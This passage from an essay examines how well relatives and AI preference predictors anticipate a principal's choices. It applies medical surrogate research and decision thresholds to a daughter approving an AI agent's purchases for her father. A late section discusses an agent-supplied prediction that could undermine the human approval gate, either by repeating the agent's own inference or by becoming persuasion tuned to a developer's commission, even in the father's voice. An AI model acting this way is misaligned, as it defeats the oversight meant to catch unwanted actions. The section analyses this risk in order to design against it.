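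Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates how well the surrogates did. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa attributes nearly all of the agreement to chance, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. Bryant's team prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1, which puts chance agreement in the first scenario at about 5 per cent instead of 95 and so gives a score of 0.96. Kappa is also unstable here because it depends on so few refusals. If the surrogates had correctly predicted one more of the five, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to about 0.35.

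A hospital can use the 96 per cent to estimate how often a surrogate's answer will match the patient's, but the one refusal in five is a better measure of whether surrogates can tell unusual patients from ordinary ones. Similarly, respondents in the Swiss survey did best when predicting whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, which 81 per cent answered correctly. But about 95 per cent of people in the survey would forgo it, so giving that answer for every partner would have been more accurate.

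Approvals are likely to far outnumber rejections at an approval gate too. If the father would approve 95 of his agent's next 100 proposals and his daughter approves all 100, she matches him 95 per cent of the time, but he gains nothing from having an approver because she lets through the five he would have rejected.

### Her own answer in place of his

Surrogates make systematic mistakes. Many use projection, taking their own preferences as a guide to the other person's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, measured this in 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, first for themselves and later as they thought their relative would.

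On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and only 0.42 with the relative's, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. When the researchers removed the influence of the predictor's own ranking, the correlation with the relative's fell to 0.26. They calculated that 38 per cent of the predictors' accuracy came from what the two relatives had in common rather than from knowledge of each other. Everyone ranked the statements for themselves first, in the same session, which may have pulled their predictions towards their own views.

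Participants also predicted whether a relative would find outcomes such as living in a nursing home acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge. Siblings were right 67 per cent of the time, husbands and wives 55 per cent, and parents and children 35 per cent, which is about as accurate as guessing at random. There were only 30 pairs of each kind, and their average age was 35, so it would be rash to conclude that a father should ask his brother rather than his daughter. But when the law turns to a spouse or child, it may be more because they are close to the person than because they predict accurately.

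People who project their own wishes onto others usually don't mean to. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), 12 older couples made imaginary medical decisions for each other and then talked about how they had made them. Nearly all of them intended to do what their partner would want. When they weren't sure what that was, they considered what they would choose themselves, or what would be best for their partner.

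The daughter's own experience could make this worse. In Sulmasy's larger study, surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of predicting the patient's answer correctly, possibly because vivid memories of their own experience distracted them from what they knew about the patient. If so, a daughter who once sat through a terrible reunion might be a worse judge of this one than a daughter who has never been to any.

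Projection isn't always a mistake, however. The psychologists Stephen Hoch and Robyn Dawes argued in the 1980s that a person's own preference is evidence about other people's, because people tend to be alike. Suppose 80 per cent of people would accept some treatment, and a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient gives her own answer. Both would accept 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would refuse 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so she would be right 68 per cent of the time, which is also the average accuracy in the 16 studies. Family members who share a background and a religion may agree even more often.

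A surrogate who starts from her own preference can therefore do worse by changing her answer whenever she thinks her relative differs. The changes help only if she is right about them more than half the time. The daughter should change her answer, because her father goes to reunions and she doesn't. Given that, she can learn almost nothing more about him from her own dislike of them. On matters she has never seen him decide, such as whether to insure a parcel, her own preference may be the best guide she has.

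### Safer for him than for herself

Even a surrogate who has predicted someone's choice may not act on the prediction. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 British adults to make the same decisions once for themselves, once for their partner, and once as they thought their partner would. The patient would die without treatment, but could recover with it or be left bedbound or unaware of his surroundings. The researchers lowered the chance of recovery in steps from 90 to 10 per cent and recorded the point at which each person stopped accepting the treatment.

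People expected their partners to stop accepting treatment at about the same point as they would themselves. But when they decided for their partner, they continued until the chance of recovery was nearly five percentage points lower than where they had predicted the partner would stop. The study shows that people depart from their own predictions, usually to keep someone they love alive, but it can't show whether those predictions were right, because nobody asked the partners. Couples who had discussed the subject felt they knew each other's wishes better, but they were no more likely to decide as they had predicted.

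People are also cautious when choosing for strangers. In *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), students chose between living with an illness and a treatment that would either cure it or kill the patient. They accepted less risk of death for an unknown fellow student than for themselves. Reminding them of the other student's family, or of their own legal responsibility, made no clear difference. The gap between the risk they accepted for themselves and for the other student was about a quarter as large for minor illnesses such as headaches as for grave ones such as paraplegia. The extra caution may shrink when less is at stake, although choosing the treatment for a headache still meant risking someone's life.

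Many people also seem reluctant to gamble on a stranger's behalf, even when they would take the gamble themselves and know the stranger would too. In the second experiment in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), 600 people decided for strangers choosing between a certain sum and a lottery. In the main example, the options were €15 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of €20. The deciders could leave the choice to the stranger or impose one of the options, and they earned nothing either way. One stranger didn't know the odds, but the deciders were told which option he would have picked if he had. When he and the decider both preferred the certain money, the decider imposed it in 79.6 per cent of cases. When both preferred the lottery, the decider imposed it in only 52.2 per cent.

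The cautious choice is harder to identify at an approval gate. Refusing the fare feels safe because no money leaves the account, but refusing costs the father $300 if he wants to go. The daughter is likely to feel the two mistakes differently, because a wrong approval leaves a $600 charge that she authorized, while after a wrong refusal he may only complain about the airline's prices. If she is protecting herself from blame, she will refuse too often, and she may well believe she is being careful with his money.

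### What she thinks he ought to want

The daughter may know exactly what her father wants and still think he should want something better. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied this in a laboratory in Cologne, where 303 people decided which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu offered a choice of €15 in six months, €2 now plus €12 in six months, or €4 now plus €2 in six months. The deciders could remove options or advise against them, and they gained nothing from what the stranger chose.

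Participants removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5 per cent of the time. When they removed something, 65 per cent said the stranger was better off with the shorter menu. One wrote to the stranger that "Patience is a virtue." About 38 per cent never removed anything.

Ambuehl and colleagues' results suggest that people who restrict others' choices hold them to their own ideals. Among those who removed options, the most patient people set limits about €1 tighter than the least patient, when the greatest possible difference was €5. If people had instead been protecting others from a weakness they had themselves, such as difficulty saving, the least patient would have set the tightest limits. The researchers had measured everyone's patience online several days earlier, using choices that looked quite different, so people weren't just trying to appear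 consistent.

Believing that people should be left alone did surprisingly little to stop participants from imposing their own preferences. When the researchers required everyone to pick a single option for the stranger, those who had never removed anything seemed to impose their own level of patience about as much as the rest. An approval gate also requires a choice. The daughter may sincerely think that her father should run his own life, but she still has to answer yes or no, and her own view of what is sensible can determine her answer.

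The deciders did take into account what they learned about the stranger. They allowed more impatience to people who said they were happy being impatient than to those who said they often regretted it. So it might help the daughter to know that her father has never regretted a reunion, even though he grumbles about all of them.

Their forecasts of what strangers would choose also bear on Hoch and Dawes's argument. Among people who removed options, the least patient expected strangers to take about €1.27 more straight away than the most patient expected, so both groups were projecting. Yet on two of the menus, the whole group took an average of €0.97 early for themselves and expected strangers to take €1.93, assuming that other people had less self-control. If the strangers were much like them, as people in such experiments usually are, the group would have predicted better by projecting more.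 A daughter who thinks her father is hopeless with money could be making the same mistake.

Some surrogates don't try to choose what the other person would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for others. Five rejected the idea of a tool to predict the patient's wishes because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A wider theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how these decisions are made. If many approvers feel the same way, telling them to choose what the principal would choose may not change what they do.

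### From ventilators to plane tickets

Decisions about comas and ventilators may seem a poor guide to buying plane tickets, because the daughter should find her father's purchases easier to predict. She has watched him spend money for decades, but hardly anyone has watched a relative choose life support. He also knows what he wants to buy, while a healthy person who answers questions about a coma is guessing at his own future wishes.

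But some medical wishes are easy to predict because most people share them. Most Americans don't want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, so a surrogate can often be right without knowing the patient. People disagree much more about reunions, hotels and a reasonable price for a haircut. The Swiss couples also did worse on a question of personal taste. Only 8 per cent were wrong about their partner's wishes on life-prolonging treatment, but 42 per cent misjudged whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner. If this pattern holds for purchases, an approver who relies on what most people want will be wrong more often about holidays than about life support, and will need to know more about the individual.

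The money experiments suggest that people use the same substitutes outside hospitals. Grossmann found that when people imposed an option on a stranger whose preference they knew, their own preference influenced them about as much as the stranger's did. They also thought an option was more popular if they preferred it themselves. Those who preferred the certain money thought that 76 per cent of people would choose it, while those who preferred the lottery thought that 60 per cent would choose the certain money.

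These people were all deciding for strangers, mostly about sums under €20. The daughter knows and loves her father, which should improve her predictions but may also give her stronger opinions about what he ought to do. She will probably project her own preferences onto him and be cautious. It is much less certain how often she will be wrong about a plane ticket, and the 68 per cent from the medical studies is only a rough starting point.

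### How sure she has to be

The break-even calculation for the reunion fare can be turned into a rule for any request. Suppose that the daughter can't reach her father, the action is within her authority, and she wants to answer as he would. Let *p* be the probability that he would say yes, *L* his loss if she approves something he would have refused, and *G* his loss if she refuses something he would have approved. Approving costs him (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and refusing costs him *p* × *G*. She should approve when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

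*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

For the reunion, *L* is $600 and *G* is $300, so the threshold is 600/900, or two-thirds, as before. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so it is two-thirds whenever a wrong approval is twice as bad as a wrong refusal, whatever the purchase costs.

The threshold varies widely between requests. If he would have to pay $36 to rejoin after a $12 subscription lapsed, the threshold is only 25 per cent, so she should renew it even if she thinks he would probably have cancelled. If the airline would refund $450 of the fare, *L* falls to $150 and the threshold to one-third. For the $40,000 transfer to an unknown firm, where waiting costs $50 and he may never get the money back, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

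*G* also depends on how much he wants to go. The $300 figure assumes that he would pay $900 if he had to. If the trip is worth only $700 to him, he would pay $600 but not $900, so a wrong refusal costs him only $100, the difference between the trip's value to him and the $600 fare. The threshold then rises to 600/700, or 86 per cent. So even without Brudney's argument, the daughter has a reason to treat a man who has organised the reunion for forty years differently from one who thinks it "might be fun", because the second man loses less by missing it.

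The 68 per cent from the medical studies is how often surrogates were right overall, so using it directly as *p* in the formula would be a mistake. The chance that a particular yes or no is right also depends on how often the principal says yes. In the first stroke scenario, five surrogates said no, but four of their patients had said yes, so even when a surrogate refused the drug, the patient probably wanted it.

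The same reasoning applies to the father. Suppose he accepts 90 of every 100 invitations like this one, and his daughter correctly predicts 70 per cent of his acceptances and 70 per cent of his refusals. She will predict a refusal for 27 of the 90 he would accept and for 7 of the 10 he would decline. So when she predicts a refusal, he would accept 27 times out of 34, or 79 per cent of the time. That is above two-thirds, so she should approve the fare even when she thinks he would refuse.

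If he accepts only half of such invitations, her hunch matters much more. When she predicts a yes, she is right 70 per cent of the time, which is just enough to approve. When she predicts a no, there is a 30 per cent chance that he wants to go, so she should refuse. She would do well to start from his record and then adjust for what she knows about this trip. A statistical predictor similarly starts from the records of many people.

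The substitutes interfere with this calculation at different points. Projection distorts *p*, because she mistakes her own dislike of reunions for his. Caution raises the threshold. A wrong approval is only twice as bad as a wrong refusal, but if she is 80 per cent sure he would say yes and still refuses, she is acting as though it were at least four times as bad. If she holds him to her own ideals, she may get both *p* and the threshold right and then ignore the result because she thinks he shouldn't go.

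Overconfidence can cost him money when she is close to the threshold. If she is 80 per cent sure and that is accurate, approving saves him $120 on average. If the true figure is 68 per cent, it saves him $12, and at 60 per cent it costs him $60. Most people in the Swiss survey thought they knew their partners better than they did, so she should probably move her first estimate some way towards what his record suggests.

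### What a good study would look like

The experiments so far cover dying relatives and strangers' money, so the daughter has to combine evidence from the two. To test approvers directly, researchers could recruit several hundred pairs of principals and approvers, including parents with adult children, couples, and shop clerks with customers. For a month, an agent would propose real purchases with the principals' money.

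The principal and the approver would respond to each proposal separately. The principal would answer for himself. The approver would say what she would choose for herself, how likely he was to say yes, and whether she would approve. Batteux and colleagues collected the same three answers from people in relationships, but they did not have the other person's own answer, which the principal would supply here. The principal's decision would take effect for most proposals, and the approver's for a random fifth, so that she had a reason to take hers seriously.

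The researchers could then tell the substitutes apart. If approvers project, their predictions will be closer to their own choices than to the principals'. If they are cautious, they will refuse purchases even when their own estimates are above the threshold. Approvers who apply their ideals are harder to distinguish from cautious ones, but their refusals should depend on their values rather than the size of the possible loss. For example, a thrifty approver would refuse a $40 bottle of wine and approve a $40 book.

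A useful study would also randomly assign approvers to answer as the principal would, to serve his interests, or to check only authority and harm. Half of each group could see the principal's real answers every week, to test whether approvers improve with this feedback.

If the principals in the study would approve 97 per cent of proposals, a thousand proposals would include only about 30 that they would refuse, and a few lucky guesses would change the result. The researchers should therefore add proposals that the principals are likely to reject, and report separately how many unwanted purchases the approvers caught. They should also compare the approvers with someone who always says yes and with a simple forecast from the principal's past purchases. If daughters can't beat either, "answer as he would" is poor practical advice. If they predict well but don't act on their predictions, clearer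 instructions might be enough.

Finally, the researchers should ask the principals a month later whether they are glad they made the purchases. A father who said yes to the reunion may wish he had stayed at home. If approvers were good at predicting which purchases principals would regret, that would be the best evidence yet for letting a daughter consider her father's interests as well as his likely answer.

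## Whether statistical and AI predictors know the principal better

A forecast based on the father's own record wouldn't be skewed by his daughter's dislike of reunions, so it might be more accurate than her guess. Medical ethicists have discussed a similar replacement for relatives' guesses since at least 2007, when Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a very simple rule.

### A rule that tied with the relatives

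They called their idea a population-based treatment indicator. A doctor would enter a patient's condition and characteristics, such as pneumonia and severe Alzheimer's disease in a highly educated Native American man of 70, and a computer would report what share of similar people would want antibiotics.

Nobody had collected the data for this, so the researchers tested a crude version that treated everyone alike. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The researchers based this rule on opinion surveys. In one, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

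To score the rule, Shalowitz and colleagues used scenarios from the studies of surrogates that reported both how many patients wanted the treatment and how often surrogates predicted correctly. If 80 per cent of patients wanted the treatment and the rule predicted yes, the rule was right 80 per cent of the time. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Surrogates did better here than their usual 68 per cent, probably because the chosen scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to use some judgement, taking the rule to predict no when the description was discouraging and yes when it was encouraging.

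The tie reflects poorly on relatives, since the rule used no information about the individual patient. But the rule is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, and a relative might recognise some of those wishes. A rule such as "Approve any trip under $1,000 to see old friends" could be right as often as the daughter over a year and still send her father to spend a weekend with people he has fallen out with. Such a rule is more useful to her as a starting point than as a replacement for her judgment. Shalowitz and colleagues considered both uses, and a third in which people say in advance whether they would rather rely on the indicator or on a relative.

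### From surveys to a person's own emails

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal called the "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that a new patient wants a particular treatment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* gives the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The model would use the answers of thousands of people like her to estimate whether she wants intensive care.

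Critics complained that this told doctors about people like her rather than about her. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers would fine-tune the model (train it further) on one patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps interview answers. When asked about a treatment, the model would predict what that patient would choose and could also offer a reason.

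Neither predictor is in ordinary medical use. In April 2026, the personalised predictor's proposers wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they hadn't yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. The nearest thing to a prototype came from a team that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to build three models: one from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in a medical record, and one that added richer detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. That is about as accurate as surrogates usually are, but how impressive it is depends on how often predicting the same answer for everyone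 would have been right.

Other builders have involved the person while they can still object. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that people train by working through five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to incurable cancer. Some of the personalised predictor's proposers have since proposed a "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's values might change and how they would later judge a decision, though nobody has shown that such a model works. For the father, it would predict whether he will be glad of the ticket, not just whether he would buy it.

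### The person or the average person

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" towards ever more personal predictors, driven by the assumption that more detailed data will make predictions better match what patients want. The best test of this assumption so far comes from outside medicine. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined how well language models predict particular people's answers to surveys and experiments when given a description, or persona, of each person.

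Ahn and colleagues separated each answer into the average answer and the person's deviation from it. Suppose that people rate reunions at 60 out of 100 on average, and the father rates them at 85. His deviation is 25. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will look accurate if most people are close to 60, even though it makes the same prediction for the father and for a man who dreads reunions. So the researchers checked whether models could beat a baseline that gave everyone the average of other people's answers to the same question. They also measured how much of the variation in people's deviations the models could explain.

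| Data | Model's accuracy (0–100) | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 studies with one pool of participants | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey of 2,058 people from the same pool | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the models in all four datasets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average was based on other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. Nobody will have such answers for most of an agent's proposals either. But the comparison shows that a model can score over 70 even when its predictions reflect very little about the individual. The predictions did reflect something about each person, since the 4.4 per cent in the first row fell to almost nothing when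 the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else.

People's answers also vary from one day to the next, and no model can predict that part. In the second dataset, participants answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 per cent of the variation in their deviations was stable. Only 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions; for example, someone might love reunions and hate cruises. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

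Richer personas helped only slightly. In the first dataset, the variation explained rose from 0.1 per cent with an empty persona to 2.2 per cent with demographic facts and 4.4 per cent with a full record of earlier survey answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, though considerably stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures may be out of date. Fine-tuning on human answers made the question-specific predictions worse in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could test it. This counts against the personalised predictor but doesn't test it directly, because the fine-tuned models learned from many people's survey answers, not from one person's writing.

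These findings weaken some of the evidence for the personalised predictor. Its proposers cite a study by Park and others in which agents built from interviews scored about 85 per cent. This score is the share of participants' answers that the agents predicted correctly, divided by the share that participants themselves repeated two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, an agent scoring 85 per cent would have predicted 68 per cent correctly. Ahn and colleagues didn't test Park's agents, but when they scored similar models this way, the models reached 89 per cent and the average answer reached 92.6 per cent.

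Smaller tests have mostly produced similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted treatment choices with about 70 per cent accuracy. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. But in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe such results as predictions of average choices, and say it remained unclear whether models could predict the choices of individuals who differ from the average. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney hardly improved at predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task, so the language models failed to use information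 that the examples contained.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that language models' valuations in spending decisions came closer to human benchmarks when the models were told that the user had preferred cheaper options in the past. This information might stop an agent from overpaying in general, but matching a human benchmark doesn't show that the model can predict what this father would pay to see his classmates.

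So if the daughter wants to predict her father's answer, she should probably care more about whether the model has data on his past decisions of this kind than about how much other information it has on him. A list of his last 30 trips, along with the ones he turned down, may be more useful than ten years of his email. The list is still weaker evidence than the repeated survey questions, because no two reunions are the same.

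### Letting the principal check the model

The father could try out the predictor before he leaves and correct its mistakes. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried something similar with 12 people in the UK. Each helped write a description of themselves for an AI agent that would represent their preferences about home energy. They compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios and refined the description where the answers differed. Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

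Fell then gave new scenarios to people and agents separately, with mixed results. Agents did best where most people gave the same answer, which is also where knowing the individual mattered least. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid.

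Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and people's opinions on unfamiliar subjects aren't very stable. But participants had mostly seen their agents succeed, because they had kept correcting the agents on the test scenarios. Some also changed their minds to match the agent, which made it look more accurate than it had been. The father could easily finish such a session trusting a predictor that can predict his views on hotels but not on reunions. He would learn more about its accuracy by answering 20 new requests before seeing its predictions.

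### Unnecessary or unhelpful

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors (P4s) are unnecessary when someone's emails and messages show what they would want, because the family can read those. If the emails and messages don't show this, the model still produces an answer, but bases it on patterns in other people's writing.

In her example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged, and if she survives she will be paralysed. A month earlier, she had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked up to a machine. A predictor trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself is better evidence because it shows when she said this, to whom, and whether she was joking. If Alice had never discussed anything relevant, the predictor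 might give an equally confident answer that she wanted to live, and her family couldn't tell that the answer was a guess.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. More recently, she had told a friend she was having doubts. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

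Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a patient preference retriever, which searches a person's records and quotes what they said for and against a treatment, with dates and links. The family and doctors weigh the quotations. For the reunion, the daughter might see "Never again" from an email her father sent after the last one, next to his message from March asking a classmate whether the date was fixed. She could judge whether "Never again" was a joke, which she couldn't do if she saw only a percentage.

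A retriever may miss something relevant, and it exposes more of the person's private life than a prediction would. Marchegiani mentions that a search could reveal an affair to the family. Many older people hide much smaller things from their children, and a father who would happily let a machine guess his answer might not want his daughter to read his messages to classmates.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* addresses some of Marchegiani's worries, although it appeared a month before her paper. Its authors regard a model's tendency to fall back on other people's views as a technical problem that better fine-tuning might solve. They point out that relatives also work from incomplete memories, and that nobody can be certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. They argue that a predictor should therefore only have to improve on current practice,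 and that families would use it alongside their own knowledge. It could even cite an email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. It would then be doing much of what the retriever does, although somebody should check that the email exists.

The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is either plain or absent, but often it is scattered. The father may never have mentioned this reunion, but he may have travelled to two funerals of old friends, skipped a cousin's wedding, and complained about every flight since 2019. None of these shows on its own whether he would want to go, and a good predictor might combine them better than his daughter could.

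Ahn and colleagues' results support both sides. On questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variation. On questions outside that task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7. This fits Marchegiani's claim that predictors work when the record bears on the question, although the study doesn't establish whether the other records lacked the information or the model failed to use it. But a simple statistical method, trained on how other participants had answered the same question, got two to three times as much from the same records as the language model did. So indirect evidence can be informative if one also knows how similar people answered. Marchegiani would object that this is population statistics again, and that it fails to respect the person even when it is accurate.

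### Whether a choice inferred from others can be his

This objection predates language models. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* reports the view that surrogates should reach the right answer for the reasons the patient would rely on. A woman might refuse intensive care because she wants to die at home with her dogs. A predictor that reaches the same answer because most women of 65 with her education refuse has ignored her reasons. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 publications and found that this worry about autonomy recurs. Marchegiani reports that Annoni goes further, holding that respecting autonomy requires a preference the patient expressed through some act of self-determination. By that standard, an inference from old emails would often fail too.

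The predictor's defenders reply that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma, it helps to know this even if nobody understands why. That seems right, though it is a limited point. Relatives also generalise about people constantly. A daughter who thinks "men his age like to see their old friends" is relying on rather poor demographic statistics. The objection is more persuasive against treating the prediction as the patient's own decision than against using it as evidence. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to improve best-interests decisions, which avoids claiming that a prediction is the patient's own decision.

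The father can also decide whether he minds his daughter using a predictor. In a survey of 1,169 patients that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9 per cent would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. If he agrees to her using one while he is away, she is following a choice he actually made when she relies on it. If he says he finds the idea creepy, she shouldn't consult one behind his back, however accurate it is.

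### People who leave thin records

Predictions will probably be worst for people the data describe badly. Ahmad (2025), in *ALGORITHMIC FAIRNESS IN AI SURROGATES FOR END-OF-LIFE DECISION-MAKING*, notes that medical records often contain little about the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust of hospitals and partly because of cultural differences. A model trained on those orders could learn the mistrust as though it were a preference. Forcing it to recommend such orders equally often for every group wouldn't fix this, because that would also erase differences that reflect what patients want.

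Ahmad adds that the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, she may die, whereas if it wrongly predicts that she would accept it, doctors and family can still review the mistake. One group could therefore suffer far more of the fatal errors than another, even if the model is equally accurate overall for both.

If the principal is a father who pays in cash, sees his friends in person and writes to his sister in Cantonese, a predictor will have much less information about him than about a man who has spent 20 years online. It may fill the gaps with the habits of people who are online more. His records may also be misleading if his daughter has been ordering things from his account. A predictor should show how much evidence it has about him, because "78 per cent likely to approve" doesn't tell an approver whether the estimate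 is based on his own behaviour or on other people's.

### What surrogates want from a predictor

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, 21 of whom would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some liked having a starting point, and one woman, deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought it might be reassuring to feel less alone.

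The study's abstract says that the other five all went by the patient's best interests, but its results section attributes such a view to only two of them. Another doubted that anyone could supply accurate information about a patient who had nobody close, and one worried that algorithms discriminate.

Nearly everyone, including supporters, wanted surrogates to decide how to use the prediction, because surrogates had the responsibility. Patients tend to disagree. In earlier research, most preferred whichever method predicted their wishes more accurately, even if another would be easier on their families. Patients have a better claim than surrogates to decide this, and a father with full capacity has an even stronger claim. His daughter is doing him a favour and may stop if she dislikes the tool, but it is up to him whether a forecast should influence how she spends his money.

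Several surrogates said that a predictor would help other people but not them, because they already knew what their relative wanted. They may have been right, but an overconfident surrogate would say the same. In a Yale study based on interviews with 349 veterans, surrogates' confidence far exceeded their knowledge of what the patients wanted (Cui, 2018, *surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences*).

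### When the prediction contradicts her guess

The interview study suggests making the prediction a "soft default", which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that a very accurate predictor might oblige surrogates to obey it, even when they think something else would be better for the patient. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-proposed the personalised predictor, told Kusterbeck that people can give it some weight without following it blindly.

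How much weight to give each prediction depends on the information behind it. Suppose that the predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that the father wants to go, and that its past predictions of 80 per cent have been right 80 per cent of the time. His daughter, who correctly predicts 70 per cent of his acceptances and 70 per cent of his refusals, thinks he doesn't want to go.

The predictor's odds are 4 to 1 in favour. She would guess no in 30 per cent of the cases where he wants to go and in 70 per cent of those where he doesn't, so her guess multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7:

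4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 63 per cent. That is just short of the two-thirds she needs to approve the fare, so her doubt changes the answer.

This calculation counts her guess as separate evidence. If her only reason for thinking he will stay at home is his message complaining about his knees, and the predictor has already used that message, her guess adds nothing. The probability stays at 80 per cent, and she should approve. But if he told her on the phone last night that he has quarrelled with the organiser, she should ignore the predictor's 80 per cent, because it was calculated without the most important fact.

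She needs to see what the prediction is based on. If it is based on her father's own words or on similar trips, she should take it seriously, particularly if it reminds her of something she had forgotten. If it only reflects what men of his age usually do, she should start from it and adjust for what she knows about him. If it comes with no explanation and no record of past success, she should give it little weight. Her own confidence is a poor way to choose between her guess and the prediction. It would also help her to write down her guess before looking at the prediction, since Fell's participants sometimes shifted towards their agents' answers. If the two still disagree and her father can answer a text, she has good reason to send him one.

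### When the agent supplies the prediction

An AI company could easily add a prediction to each approval request that the father would probably say yes. The prediction may be worthless if the same model also chooses the agent's actions. If the agent proposes only actions the model predicts he would accept, every request will come with a favourable prediction, including the ones he would hate, which the approver is supposed to catch.

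The agent finds the invitation in the father's inbox, infers that he wants to go, and looks for a fare. If the same model is then asked whether he would approve, it makes the same inference again, and the daughter could easily mistake that for a second opinion. Using another company's model would help, but probably not completely, because models tend to share patterns such as giving more uniform answers than people do.

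The developer may also gain when the daughter says yes. If a company earns a commission on each booking, or trains its agent to finish as many tasks as possible, a prediction that her father would approve can become a way to persuade her. The prediction would be even more persuasive if it appeared on her phone in his own voice, as "I'd love to see the old gang again." Marchegiani warns that a predictor that imitates a patient's style can make a guess sound like the patient's actual wishes.

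A safer design would keep the predictor separate from the agent and not show it the agent's argument for the purchase, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewer of commands. The developer would also publish how many of the father's own refusals the predictor had forecast.

The predictor also shouldn't learn from the daughter's answers as if they were her father's. If she turns down three trips this week because she thinks travel is a waste, and the system records the refusals under his name, it will start to predict that he dislikes travelling. Next time, its prediction will match her answer, and she will take that as confirmation that she knows him well.

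## Whether instructions given in advance can settle the decision

The father could spare his daughter most of this guessing by deciding before he leaves. If he writes, "Book the reunion if you can get me there for under $700," she doesn't have to predict his answer or judge whether the trip would do him good, and her own opinion of reunions no longer matters. On this view, the principal should decide beforehand, and the approver should carry out his decision.

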